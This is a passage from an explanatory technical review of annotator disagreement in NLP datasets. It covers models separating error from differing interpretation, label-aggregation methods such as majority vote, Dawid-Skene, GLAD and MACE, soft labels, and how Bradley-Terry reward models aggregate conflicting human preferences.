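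An unpopular label is often not an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had chosen each. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. When they ranked labels by how many of the other annotators accepted the explanations for them, 47 of the lowest 100 were errors. A developer who discards rare labels as mistakes would also discard many that the annotators who gave them still defended a month later.

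### Splitting disagreement into components

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychology and survey research, in which every answer is a true value plus error. When annotator i labels item j on occasion t, the inclination to give the correct label is

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

A logistic function converts this inclination into a probability. The first term, μⱼ, stands for the item's true label, and the other three describe what can lead annotators to choose a different one.

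Item difficulty, βⱼ, affects everyone who sees the item. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", for example, "that can talk" could grammatically describe either the bird or the cage. Annotator tendency, ρᵢ, is specific to one person and persists across items. Someone who knows little about medicine may keep marking true medical claims as false. Situational noise, σᵢⱼₜ, changes from one occasion to the next. A tired annotator might mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" as false despite knowing it is true.

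This version assumes one correct label per item. To allow for differences in interpretation, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the lasting difference between annotator i's reading of item j and the shared reading. For example, one person may always consider "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and neither is making a mistake.

They applied these ideas to the reviews that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected. Their main test models the probability that a reviewer accepts a writer's explanation:

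logit P(accept) = α + item + writer + reviewer + writer–reviewer pair

The pair term measures alignment, or whether two particular people accept each other's reasoning more often than their general habits would predict. Most of the variance should lie between items if everyone were aiming at one correct label, while more of it should lie between annotators and between pairs if people held different but consistent views. The average probability of acceptance was about 91%, and the last column below shows how much this probability falls when one term is one standard deviation less favourable.

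| Source of variation | Variance | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | 76% |
| Item | 0.94 | 78% |
| Writer–reviewer pair | 0.23 | 86% |
| Writer | 0.02 | 89% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared truth, but the estimates don't justify a conclusion that strong. The largest component, the reviewer's, measures how readily a person accepts explanations, and a strict and a lenient reviewer may agree completely about the right label. The pair component comes closer to measuring differences in interpretation, but its variance is only a quarter of the item component's. It also includes the four cases in which people reviewed their own work, so it may partly reflect people favoring their own explanations. All the annotator estimates depend on only four people. Chew and colleagues accept that a shared shortcut could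 make two annotators agree as easily as a shared view could.

The data also cannot measure situational noise properly, because no annotator labelled the same item twice. In a separate model of departures from the consensus label, Chew and colleagues scored each label in two ways and treated the two scores as if they came from different occasions. The small variance between these "trials" (0.05) reflects the effect of the scoring rule, not how much a person's judgements change when repeated.

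*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that the four annotators had lasting habits. A classifier trained to recognise which of them had written a label and explanation was right 57% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples. The annotators used the three labels in different proportions, but their explanations also differed in length and phrasing. The classifier could have recognised them largely by their writing style, so its success does not prove that they had different standards for deciding what follows from a text.

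### What wording and background explain

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether annotator disagreement can be predicted from words such as "not", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence. Across 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, these words explained only about 3–5% of the variation in disagreement. Among the items that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had reviewed, Choi detected no difference in the share of errors between sentences with and without these words. The words might explain more in a sample of ordinary items, since ChaosNLI's were chosen for their difficulty.

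Text predicts disagreement somewhat better when people rate offensive, hateful or toxic language. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to estimate how much a comment's ratings would vary. The estimates correlated with the actual variation at about 0.3 to 0.45. One comment condemned men who use degrading words for their girlfriends, and quoted the words. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some people react to the words themselves and others to the writer's intention.

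Annotators who disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive often notice the same words. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts near this boundary in HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Pairs who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.586 in the words they highlighted, where 1 means identical selections. Pairs who chose the same label had an average overlap of 0.568, which is not significantly different. The paper infers that annotators read the posts alike but set different thresholds for hate. This is plausible, but a slur is easy to spot, and a careless annotator could highlight it and still miss that the writer was quoting someone else.

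Thresholds can depend on an annotator's beliefs. The best-known study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), compared toxicity ratings by people with different identities and political views. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. These opposite effects could offset each other in an average over all posts, making the beliefs look unimportant.

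This may help explain why demographic traits often predict little by themselves. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed more than 205,000 ratings from over 8,000 annotators in four datasets of harmful language. Their statistical model included annotators' traits, features of the text and combinations of the two. It also included a separate baseline for each annotator, so that a few unusually severe raters would not be mistaken for a difference between groups.

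In the two datasets analysed in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In the other, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. These results fit the safety ratings in DICES-350, where annotators who shared a single characteristic agreed with one another about as little as annotators overall.

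Such patterns may not carry over to new annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of a third dataset into two groups with similar backgrounds. Both groups had rated the same comments under the same instructions, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the fourth dataset, the only traits with a consistent effect on their own were whether annotators were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Those answers are so close to a toxicity rating that they hardly explain it. The statistical method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so a trait that dropped out may still have a modest influence.

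### Error and taste in the two kinds of task

Missing information causes disagreement in both kinds of task. The annotators of the avenue item did not know where the speaker stood, and those comparing the PostgreSQL answers did not know what the user wanted. More context could resolve the disagreement in either case. Annotators' values also matter in both kinds of task, since people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may disagree in much the same way about whether a chatbot should refuse a request.

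Annotators disagree about length, format and literary taste mostly in generative tasks. Writing quality matters when choosing the better chatbot answer, but not when deciding whether one statement follows from another. Guidelines could impose a preferred length, but users would still want different lengths. Some disagreements about style may also come from missing information about the reader, since an explanation of quantum mechanics that suits a physicist will not suit a child.

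The amount of plain error is harder to compare. In the inference task, annotators later rejected 11.4% of their own explanations, a rate that would probably be lower on a random sample of items. For chatbot answers, the closest measure from Zhang and colleagues is the share of diverging pairs in which faulty content contributed to the dispute. This was 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other, or roughly 5–6% of all pairs in each. It does not measure how often annotators overlooked a fault, and it excludes inattention. Researchers could get a comparable error rate for preferences by having annotators explain each choice and review their explanations a month later, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for class labels.

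## Combining disagreeing class labels

Most classifiers learn from one label per item, so when annotators disagree, dataset creators have to combine their labels into one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists the usual methods: taking the majority's label, having another person inspect the item, and fitting a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. These methods all assume that the item has one correct class and that some annotators chose the wrong one.

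### Majority vote and the jury argument

Majority vote gives each item the class that most of its annotators chose. The classic argument for it comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied how often a group chooses correctly between two options. Suppose annotators make independent errors and each has the same chance, above one half, of picking the correct class. The majority is then right more often than any one annotator, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three annotators is right 78% of the time, among five 84%, and among eleven 92%.

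Annotators who work separately can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can err together because they have the same evidence, use the same concepts or work under the same distractions. Annotators all read the same text, so if a comment quotes a slur to condemn it, one hasty reader may call the comment hateful, and the next hasty one is likely to make the same mistake.

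Shared errors limit how much adding annotators can improve accuracy. Suppose one comment in ten is misleading, and annotators are right 30% of the time on misleading comments and 80% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 75%. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 90% of the time, and a very large majority almost always. With these shared errors, a majority of five is right 86% of the time, and larger groups level off at about 90% because their majority is almost always wrong on the misleading comments.

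Condorcet's argument also requires the annotators to be equally accurate. When they are not, a good annotator alone can be more accurate than a majority vote that includes weaker ones.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

Suppose three annotators choose between classes A and B, which are equally common. Annotator 1 is right 90% of the time, annotators 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On one item, annotator 1 says A and the other two say B, so majority vote picks B.

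If the correct class is A, the probability of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Since A and B were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of A (its probability given the labels) is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the majority label, B, is probably wrong.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Share of items | Chance that the majority is right |
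|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% | 95% |
| Annotator 2 or annotator 3 | 48% | 90% |
| Annotator 1 | 18% | 20% |

Over all items, majority vote is right 79% of the time, well below the 90% that annotator 1 achieves alone.

The best way to combine the labels is a weighted vote. With two equally common classes, an annotator who is right with probability p should have a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for annotator 1 and 0.41 for each of the others. Six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would all have to agree to outvote annotator 1. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives the rule for any number of classes. For each class, the rule adds the logarithms of the probabilities that each annotator would give the observed label if that class were correct.

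### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Developers seldom know how accurate their annotators are, and they cannot check without the correct labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that estimates the annotators' error rates and the correct classes together, using only the annotators' labels. Dawid and Skene developed it while studying errors in patient records.

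This is possible because accurate annotators agree with others more often. In the example, annotator 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other on 52%. Write each annotator's skill as s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For two equally common classes and independent errors, the agreement rate of two annotators, doubled and reduced by 1, equals the product of their skills. The three agreement rates therefore give

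s₁s₂ = 0.16, s₁s₃ = 0.16, s₂s₃ = 0.04

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and annotator 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give an accuracy of 0.6 for each of the other two annotators. The equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and the classes swapped, so the developer must also assume that annotators are usually better than chance.

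Two annotators provide only one agreement rate, which is not enough to determine how accurate each one is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to labels from two language models. To make this workable, the researchers started the estimates from 400 items that people had labelled and assumed in advance that the models were more often right than wrong.

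The full method describes each annotator j by a confusion matrix, a table whose entry eⱼ(c, k) is the probability that the annotator gives label k to an item whose true class is c. A cautious annotator might label 98% of harmless comments correctly but only 70% of toxic ones, a difference that is lost in a single accuracy figure. The method then uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps.

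The expectation step, or E-step, takes the current confusion matrices and works out how likely each class is for each item. If p(c) is the overall frequency of class c and yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i, the probability that the item belongs to class c is

Tᵢ(c) = p(c) × ∏ⱼ eⱼ(c, yᵢⱼ) / Σ_d [ p(d) × ∏ⱼ eⱼ(d, yᵢⱼ) ]

The numerator is the calculation that gave 0.144 above, multiplied by the class frequency. The denominator sums the same quantity over every class d.

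The maximisation step, or M-step, takes those probabilities and updates the confusion matrices:

eⱼ(c, k) = (sum of Tᵢ(c) over items that j labelled k) / (sum of Tᵢ(c) over all items that j labelled)

The M-step also resets p(c) to the average of Tᵢ(c) over all items. If the true classes were certain, this step would count how often each annotator gave each label to items of each class. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

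Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". Suppose a developer runs the method on a very large set of items labelled by the three annotators, starting with the majority's labels. The first M-step compares each annotator with the majority and estimates their accuracies at 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. For an item that annotator 1 labels A and the others label B, the next E-step gives A a probability of 0.31. This probability rises by a little less each round, passes one half in the sixth and eventually reaches 0.8, when the estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

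The calculation assumes that every item has one true class, that annotators' errors are independent once that class is known, and that an annotator is equally reliable on every item of the same class.

### Item difficulty and guessing

The last of these assumptions is clearly false for many datasets, since some items are harder than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD that gives each item its own difficulty. For two classes, the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

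P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the annotator's ability and βⱼ is positive and larger for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.2. An annotator with zero ability is guessing. One with negative ability tends to choose the wrong class, so GLAD counts the label as evidence for the other class. EM estimates the abilities, difficulties and classes together.

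In a simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, half of 1,000 images were easy enough for every annotator to label correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper states that good annotators outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but with 50 annotators that ratio would have made majority vote almost perfect. Its reported error rate fits a ratio of 25 bad annotators to 1 good one.

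Dawid and Skene's method did worse because the easy images made bad annotators look more accurate than they were on the hard ones. Averaged over all images, a bad annotator is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%, so the method gives the good annotator's vote about three times the weight. On the hard images, where the annotators disagree, the good annotator's vote should get about 18 times the weight.

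Whitehill and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers label 160 photographs of smiles as real or polite. GLAD matched the experts' labels on 78% of them and majority vote on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue that Dawid and Skene's model misses patterns in real ratings. Their own model accounts for how difficult an item is, how well it separates good annotators from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

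Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were more concerned with crowdworkers who click quickly to earn more. Their model, MACE, assumes that an annotator either knows the correct label and gives it, or ignores the item and guesses. The probability that annotator j gives label k to an item of class c is

P(k | c) = θⱼ × [1 if k = c, otherwise 0] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(k)

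where θⱼ is the share of items on which the annotator tries and ξⱼ(k) is how often they choose label k when guessing. Someone who always clicks the first option has a θ near 0 and a ξ near 1 for that option. The assumption that people who try are always right is unrealistic, as Hovy and colleagues accept, but it leaves fewer numbers to estimate than a full confusion matrix does. In three datasets, θ had a correlation of about 0.9 with annotators' true accuracy. The correlation for an annotator's average kappa with the others was 0.80, 0.70 and, in a dataset where nearly everyone gave the same correct label, 0.13.

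Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested these methods on four datasets with expert labels.

| Task | Items | Median items per annotator | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 177 | 20 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Order of two events | 462 | 16 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 800 | 20 | 90% | 92% | 93% |
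| Role of a noun phrase in a text | 5,892 | 13 | 88% | 94% | 93% |

The models helped most where annotators differed most in skill. In the word-meaning task, almost everyone was over 95% accurate, so there was little to correct. The noun-phrase data came from an online game in which a few skilled players supplied most of the labels and many weaker players supplied the rest. One admitted spammer nearly always chose "new to the text", the most common class. Such a player can be right quite often, but their confusion matrix gives that label about the same probability whatever the true class, so the label has almost no effect on the E-step.

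Hovy and colleagues also raised MACE's accuracy on the inference task from 93% to 95% by dropping the 10% of items whose inferred labels were least certain. Dropping these items is useful when the uncertainty comes from poor annotators, but it can also remove items on which careful annotators disagree.

### Too few labels and shared errors

All these models need enough overlapping labels to estimate how annotators behave. In the three-annotator example, annotators 2 and 3 should agree on 52% of items, but in a sample of 100, the observed rate typically differs from this by about 5 percentage points by chance. If it were 56% and the other two rates were exactly as expected, the estimated accuracies would be 0.73 for annotator 1 and 0.67 for each of the others. Annotators 2 and 3 would then outvote annotator 1 whenever they both disagreed with that annotator, and the model would assign the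 wrong class to most of those items. Reducing the typical error to 1 point would take about 2,500 items.

Crowdworkers often label too few items for their confusion matrices to be estimated well. Half of the players in the noun-phrase game labelled 13 items or fewer, and a confusion matrix for four classes contains 12 separate probabilities. Having few labels per item adds to the difficulty, and *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes three or fewer as a challenging case. Scores based on agreement may also underrate good annotators. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) points out that someone who has items in common with only five people, three of them unreliable, will look unreliable too.

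A common remedy is to pull each person's estimated confusion matrix towards the group's average, especially when that person has labelled few items. Paun and colleagues found that this version of Dawid and Skene's model predicted new labels better than the original on the small word-meaning dataset. On the noun-phrase game data, however, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 94% for the original. They suggest that a single average could not meaningfully describe both the skilled minority and the weak majority of players.

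More data does not correct shared errors. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 are still right 60% of the time but follow the same shortcut and always give the same label. They agree with each other on 100% of items and with annotator 1 on 58%. The equations now give accuracies of 1.0 for both of them and 0.58 for annotator 1. Dawid and Skene's method would always choose the label they share, with complete certainty, and be right on 60% of items. Majority vote would also be right on 60%, but a developer would see that one annotator often dissented.

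### When there is no single correct class

The models also go wrong when annotators apply different but defensible standards. Suppose five annotators label 100 comments without making any slips. All five call 40 comments toxic and another 40 not toxic. The other 20 quote a slur to condemn it. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 always call these not toxic because of the writer's intention, and annotators 4 and 5 always call them toxic because of the word.

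Starting from majority vote, the 20 comments count as not toxic, which makes 60 such comments in all. In the M-step, annotators 1, 2 and 3 match the assumed class every time, so their estimated error rates are zero. Annotators 4 and 5 called 20 of the 60 comments toxic, so for each of them

e(not toxic, toxic) = 20 / 60 = 0.33

In the next E-step, the numerator for "toxic" on one of the disputed comments is 0.4 × 0 × 0 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. The numerator for "not toxic" is 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.07. The probability of "not toxic" is therefore 1, and the procedure stops with the same labels it started with. The dataset now records no uncertainty about comments on which the annotators split three to two, and it shows annotators 4 and 5 as wrong about a third of the non-toxic comments.

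The M-step only counts how often an annotator matches the current estimate of the true class, so a consistent difference of opinion lowers an annotator's score just as a mistake would. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". A second solution to the equations treats the 20 comments as toxic, annotators 4 and 5 as perfect, and the other three as missing a third of all toxic comments. It fits the data less well only because it attributes errors to three annotators instead of two.

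The other models also misrepresent the minority, in different ways. MACE's equation fits annotators 4 and 5 exactly if we assume that they guess on a third of all comments and always choose "toxic" when they guess. GLAD would reverse the labels of anyone who disagreed with the consensus on most items.

A developer can tell from the pattern of disagreement that the model does not fit the labels. If annotators 4 and 5 independently made errors on a third of the 60 comments, they would both be wrong on about seven. Instead, they dissent together on 20 and never separately. The developer cannot tell from this pattern alone whether the two annotators share a view or a bad habit.

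Even if there is no fact about whether a comment is toxic, majority vote can still make sense if the developer changes the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that a social fact can serve as the correct answer if it exists before the vote. The question "Would most users of this forum call the comment toxic?" has such an answer, and a majority of annotators can estimate it as a poll does, which requires annotators who are representative of the forum's users and have equal votes. Weighting annotators by how well they match the consensus would distort the estimate by giving extra votes to people with common opinions.

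### Keeping the disagreement in the dataset

Developers can also give an item a soft label instead of a single class. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each class, so each of the 20 disputed comments would be labeled 60% not toxic and 40% toxic.

A soft label shows how people responded, while a posterior probability from Dawid and Skene's model estimates which class is correct, so the right number to use depends on which of these someone wants to know. When annotator 1 said A and the other two said B, the soft label for A was 0.33 and the posterior was 0.8. If the vote shares stay the same, the difference tends to grow with more annotators. For example, if 60 out of 100 people call a comment toxic and each has an estimated accuracy of 0.6, the soft label for "toxic" is still 0.6, but the posterior is above 0.999.

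A soft label does not record who gave each answer. If two of five annotators call each disputed comment toxic, the soft label is 40% toxic whether they are the same two people every time or a different two. Storing every annotator's label under an anonymous identifier preserves this information, and anyone can later calculate a majority, a posterior or a soft label from the stored labels. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) urges dataset creators to release individual labels even if they can do so for only a small part of the data. However, detailed records about annotators from small communities may threaten their privacy.

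In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early case against reducing every item to one label. They called the ideal of a single truth a fallacy and proposed that labels from a crowd can measure the "range of reasonable interpretations" of a sentence. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later paper on the same approach, argues that datasets hide this range by using too few annotators or by forcing a consensus through majority vote.

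Aroyo and Welty also claimed that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", which is stronger than their practical argument needs. Some labels are mistakes, such as the one about the Jesuits that its annotator later rejected. Plank's position is easier to defend, because it accepts majority vote when people largely agree, for instance about whether an image contains a bird, and rejects it only where several answers are plausible. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold.

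In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) call research "perspectivist" if it treats differences between annotators as information. They argue that developers confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the group's average is statistically biased, but may belong to the community that a comment targets and understand the comment better than the others do. In that case, the average may be the prejudiced judgement. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which majority labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven major conferences between 2020 and 2025, go further and call reliance on agreed labels a "consensus trap".

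Data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' inference study give this position some support. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. A model that treats the consensus as correct would therefore count many labels as errors on the items where annotators were least likely to reject their own labels. The ninefold figure partly results from Chew and colleagues' method, because they used the annotation patterns themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

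### Objections to soft labels

A practical objection is that many systems have to give one answer. A moderation system either removes a comment or leaves it up. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that most models produce a single output, and that researchers have few ways to judge it other than comparing it with a majority label.

A system can make one decision per item without being trained on one label per item. One company might remove comments that at least 30% of people consider toxic, while another might require 60%. Soft labels let a company choose this threshold explicitly, whereas majority vote sets it at 50% by default. But when annotators apply a written policy, as in Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive approach, a single label is a reasonable goal.

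Small samples are a more serious difficulty. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, three annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time, so more than a third of such comments will appear uncontested. For another 19%, two of the three annotators will call the comment not toxic. With five annotators, the standard error of the soft label is 20 percentage points. It falls below 5 points with 100 annotators, the number used for ChaosNLI, but 100 labels on each of 30 comments cost as much as three labels on each of 1,000. Plank suggests that richer labels might reduce the number of items needed, but leaves the right balance open. More annotators will not help if they come from the wrong population. Crowdworkers in the United States are younger and more often white than the public, so even a precise soft label from them may not reflect public opinion.

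Soft labels also reflect annotators' mistakes. Suppose 80% of people consider a comment toxic and 20% do not, but everyone clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The expected share of "toxic" labels is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Random errors on two-way choices pull soft labels towards an even split, and collecting more labels does not remove the effect. At the same error rate, a comment everyone agrees on would have an expected soft label of 90% to 10%, as if one person in ten disagreed.

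If a developer knows the error rate, e, the correction is simple:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

For this example, it gives (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8. But the error rate has to be estimated from something other than disagreement, because using disagreement to measure error would again treat minority views as mistakes. Plank considers separating errors from real variation an unsolved problem, and Fleisig and colleagues expect perspectivist methods to have limited use until developers can check quality without discarding dissent.

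One method they recommend is to mix in control items that no reasonable person could disagree about. Errors on these items reveal carelessness without penalising unusual opinions, although people may make more mistakes on harder items. Annotators can also review their own labels, as they did for Weber-Genzel and colleagues, but this takes a second round of work.

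## Combining disagreeing preferences and free-form answers

Combining class labels gives each item either a single class or the share of annotators who chose each class, and anyone can inspect that result. Pairwise preferences are mostly combined later, during reward model training, where the combined result isn't visible. The reward model gives each answer one score, and training fits those scores to all the annotators' choices at once, including those that conflict.

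### From votes to scores

Most developers train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. For each comparison in the data, training tries to reduce a penalty called the loss:

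loss = ln(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it approaches zero as the preferred answer pulls ahead.

Suppose ten annotators compare A with B, and six choose A. If the developer keeps all ten votes, six push the gap between A's and B's scores up and four push it down. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A matches the 60% vote share, which happens at a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer replaces the votes with the majority's label, nothing pushes the gap down, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite gap minimizes it.

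| Score gap in favour of A | Average loss, all votes kept | Average loss, majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 2.007 | 0.007 |

In practice the gap stays finite, because developers eventually stop training and the same model also has to score other answers. But a majority label is the same whether the vote was six to four or unanimous.

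*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that some well-known preference datasets have only one annotator per pair. Their developers keep every vote by default. No single pair can show a split, but if 60% of annotators favour brisk answers, the labels on about 60% of similar pairs will favour the brisk answer, and the reward gap between the two styles will settle near 0.41.

### What the scores measure when people differ

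The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one true score and that choices vary around it at random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean when this assumption fails. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, or a momentary slip.

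They proved that training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator would prefer it to one of the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over alternatives b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof starts from the point where training can no longer reduce the loss. At that point, a tiny change in the score of answer a makes no difference to the loss, which requires

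sum over b of [predicted P(a preferred to b) − actual P(a preferred to b)] = 0

The predicted win rates for answer a can be wrong for individual rivals, but the errors must cancel out, so a's average predicted win rate equals its Borda count. Against the same set of answers, a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must be in the same order as the Borda counts.

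The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Zermelo assumed that the Bradley-Terry model correctly described the players.

Borda count can reject an answer that a majority of annotators prefer to each of the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but if first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, B wins with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2.

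| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

A beats each rival head to head, but B has the highest Borda count and the highest score. The scores imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% actually do. This error arises because everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score. If the developer removes C from the data, only the 60–40 vote between A and B remains, and A scores 0.41 higher than B. B is still a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda winners as compromises and mention the old criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

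The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. B and C are next to each other in both rankings, as they would be if C were a clumsier paraphrase of B. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so a developer who samples candidates from one can easily add such a paraphrase. Voting theorists call these near-copies clones. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that Borda count badly violates the principle that adding a clone should not change the outcome. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Its guarantee assumes that near-copies split the vote almost evenly, so it would not cover this example, in which everyone prefers B to C.

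Annotators can also exploit the rule. If just over a third of the people who want A to win claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop below 0.60 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Paid annotators with no stake in the finished model have little reason to do so, but users who rate answers in a chat product might.

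### Strength of preference

Counting choices also leaves out how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on their choices, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This saves the majority a little reading, but low-income students may miss information they need to afford college.

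An answer's utility is how much it is worth to someone. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A gets the higher score, with 60% of the votes. But B has the higher average utility, at 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

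More comparisons would not correct the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical populations. In the first, half of the people would gain 3 from getting B instead of A, and the other half would lose 1. In the second, half would gain 1 and half would lose 3. Both populations split evenly between the answers, yet B is better on average in the first and A in the second. Any method that uses only the choices must rank the answers the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

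Borda count and average utility agree when people's utilities vary independently and by the same amount for every answer. Variation from passing moods and slips might meet this condition, but variation from a group with a large stake in one answer does not.

Developers could ask for numerical ratings, since a model that learns to predict ratings will learn their average. However, people use rating scales differently, as the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* did. People can also exaggerate their ratings to shift the average. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. This person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority feels. Average utility is also not always a good target, because Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering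 to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

People's errors can supply some of the missing information. Suppose each user in the example chooses at random, with the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that user's own utilities. Those who slightly prefer A then choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always choose B. A's share of the vote falls to 0.6 × 0.73, or about 44%, so B wins.

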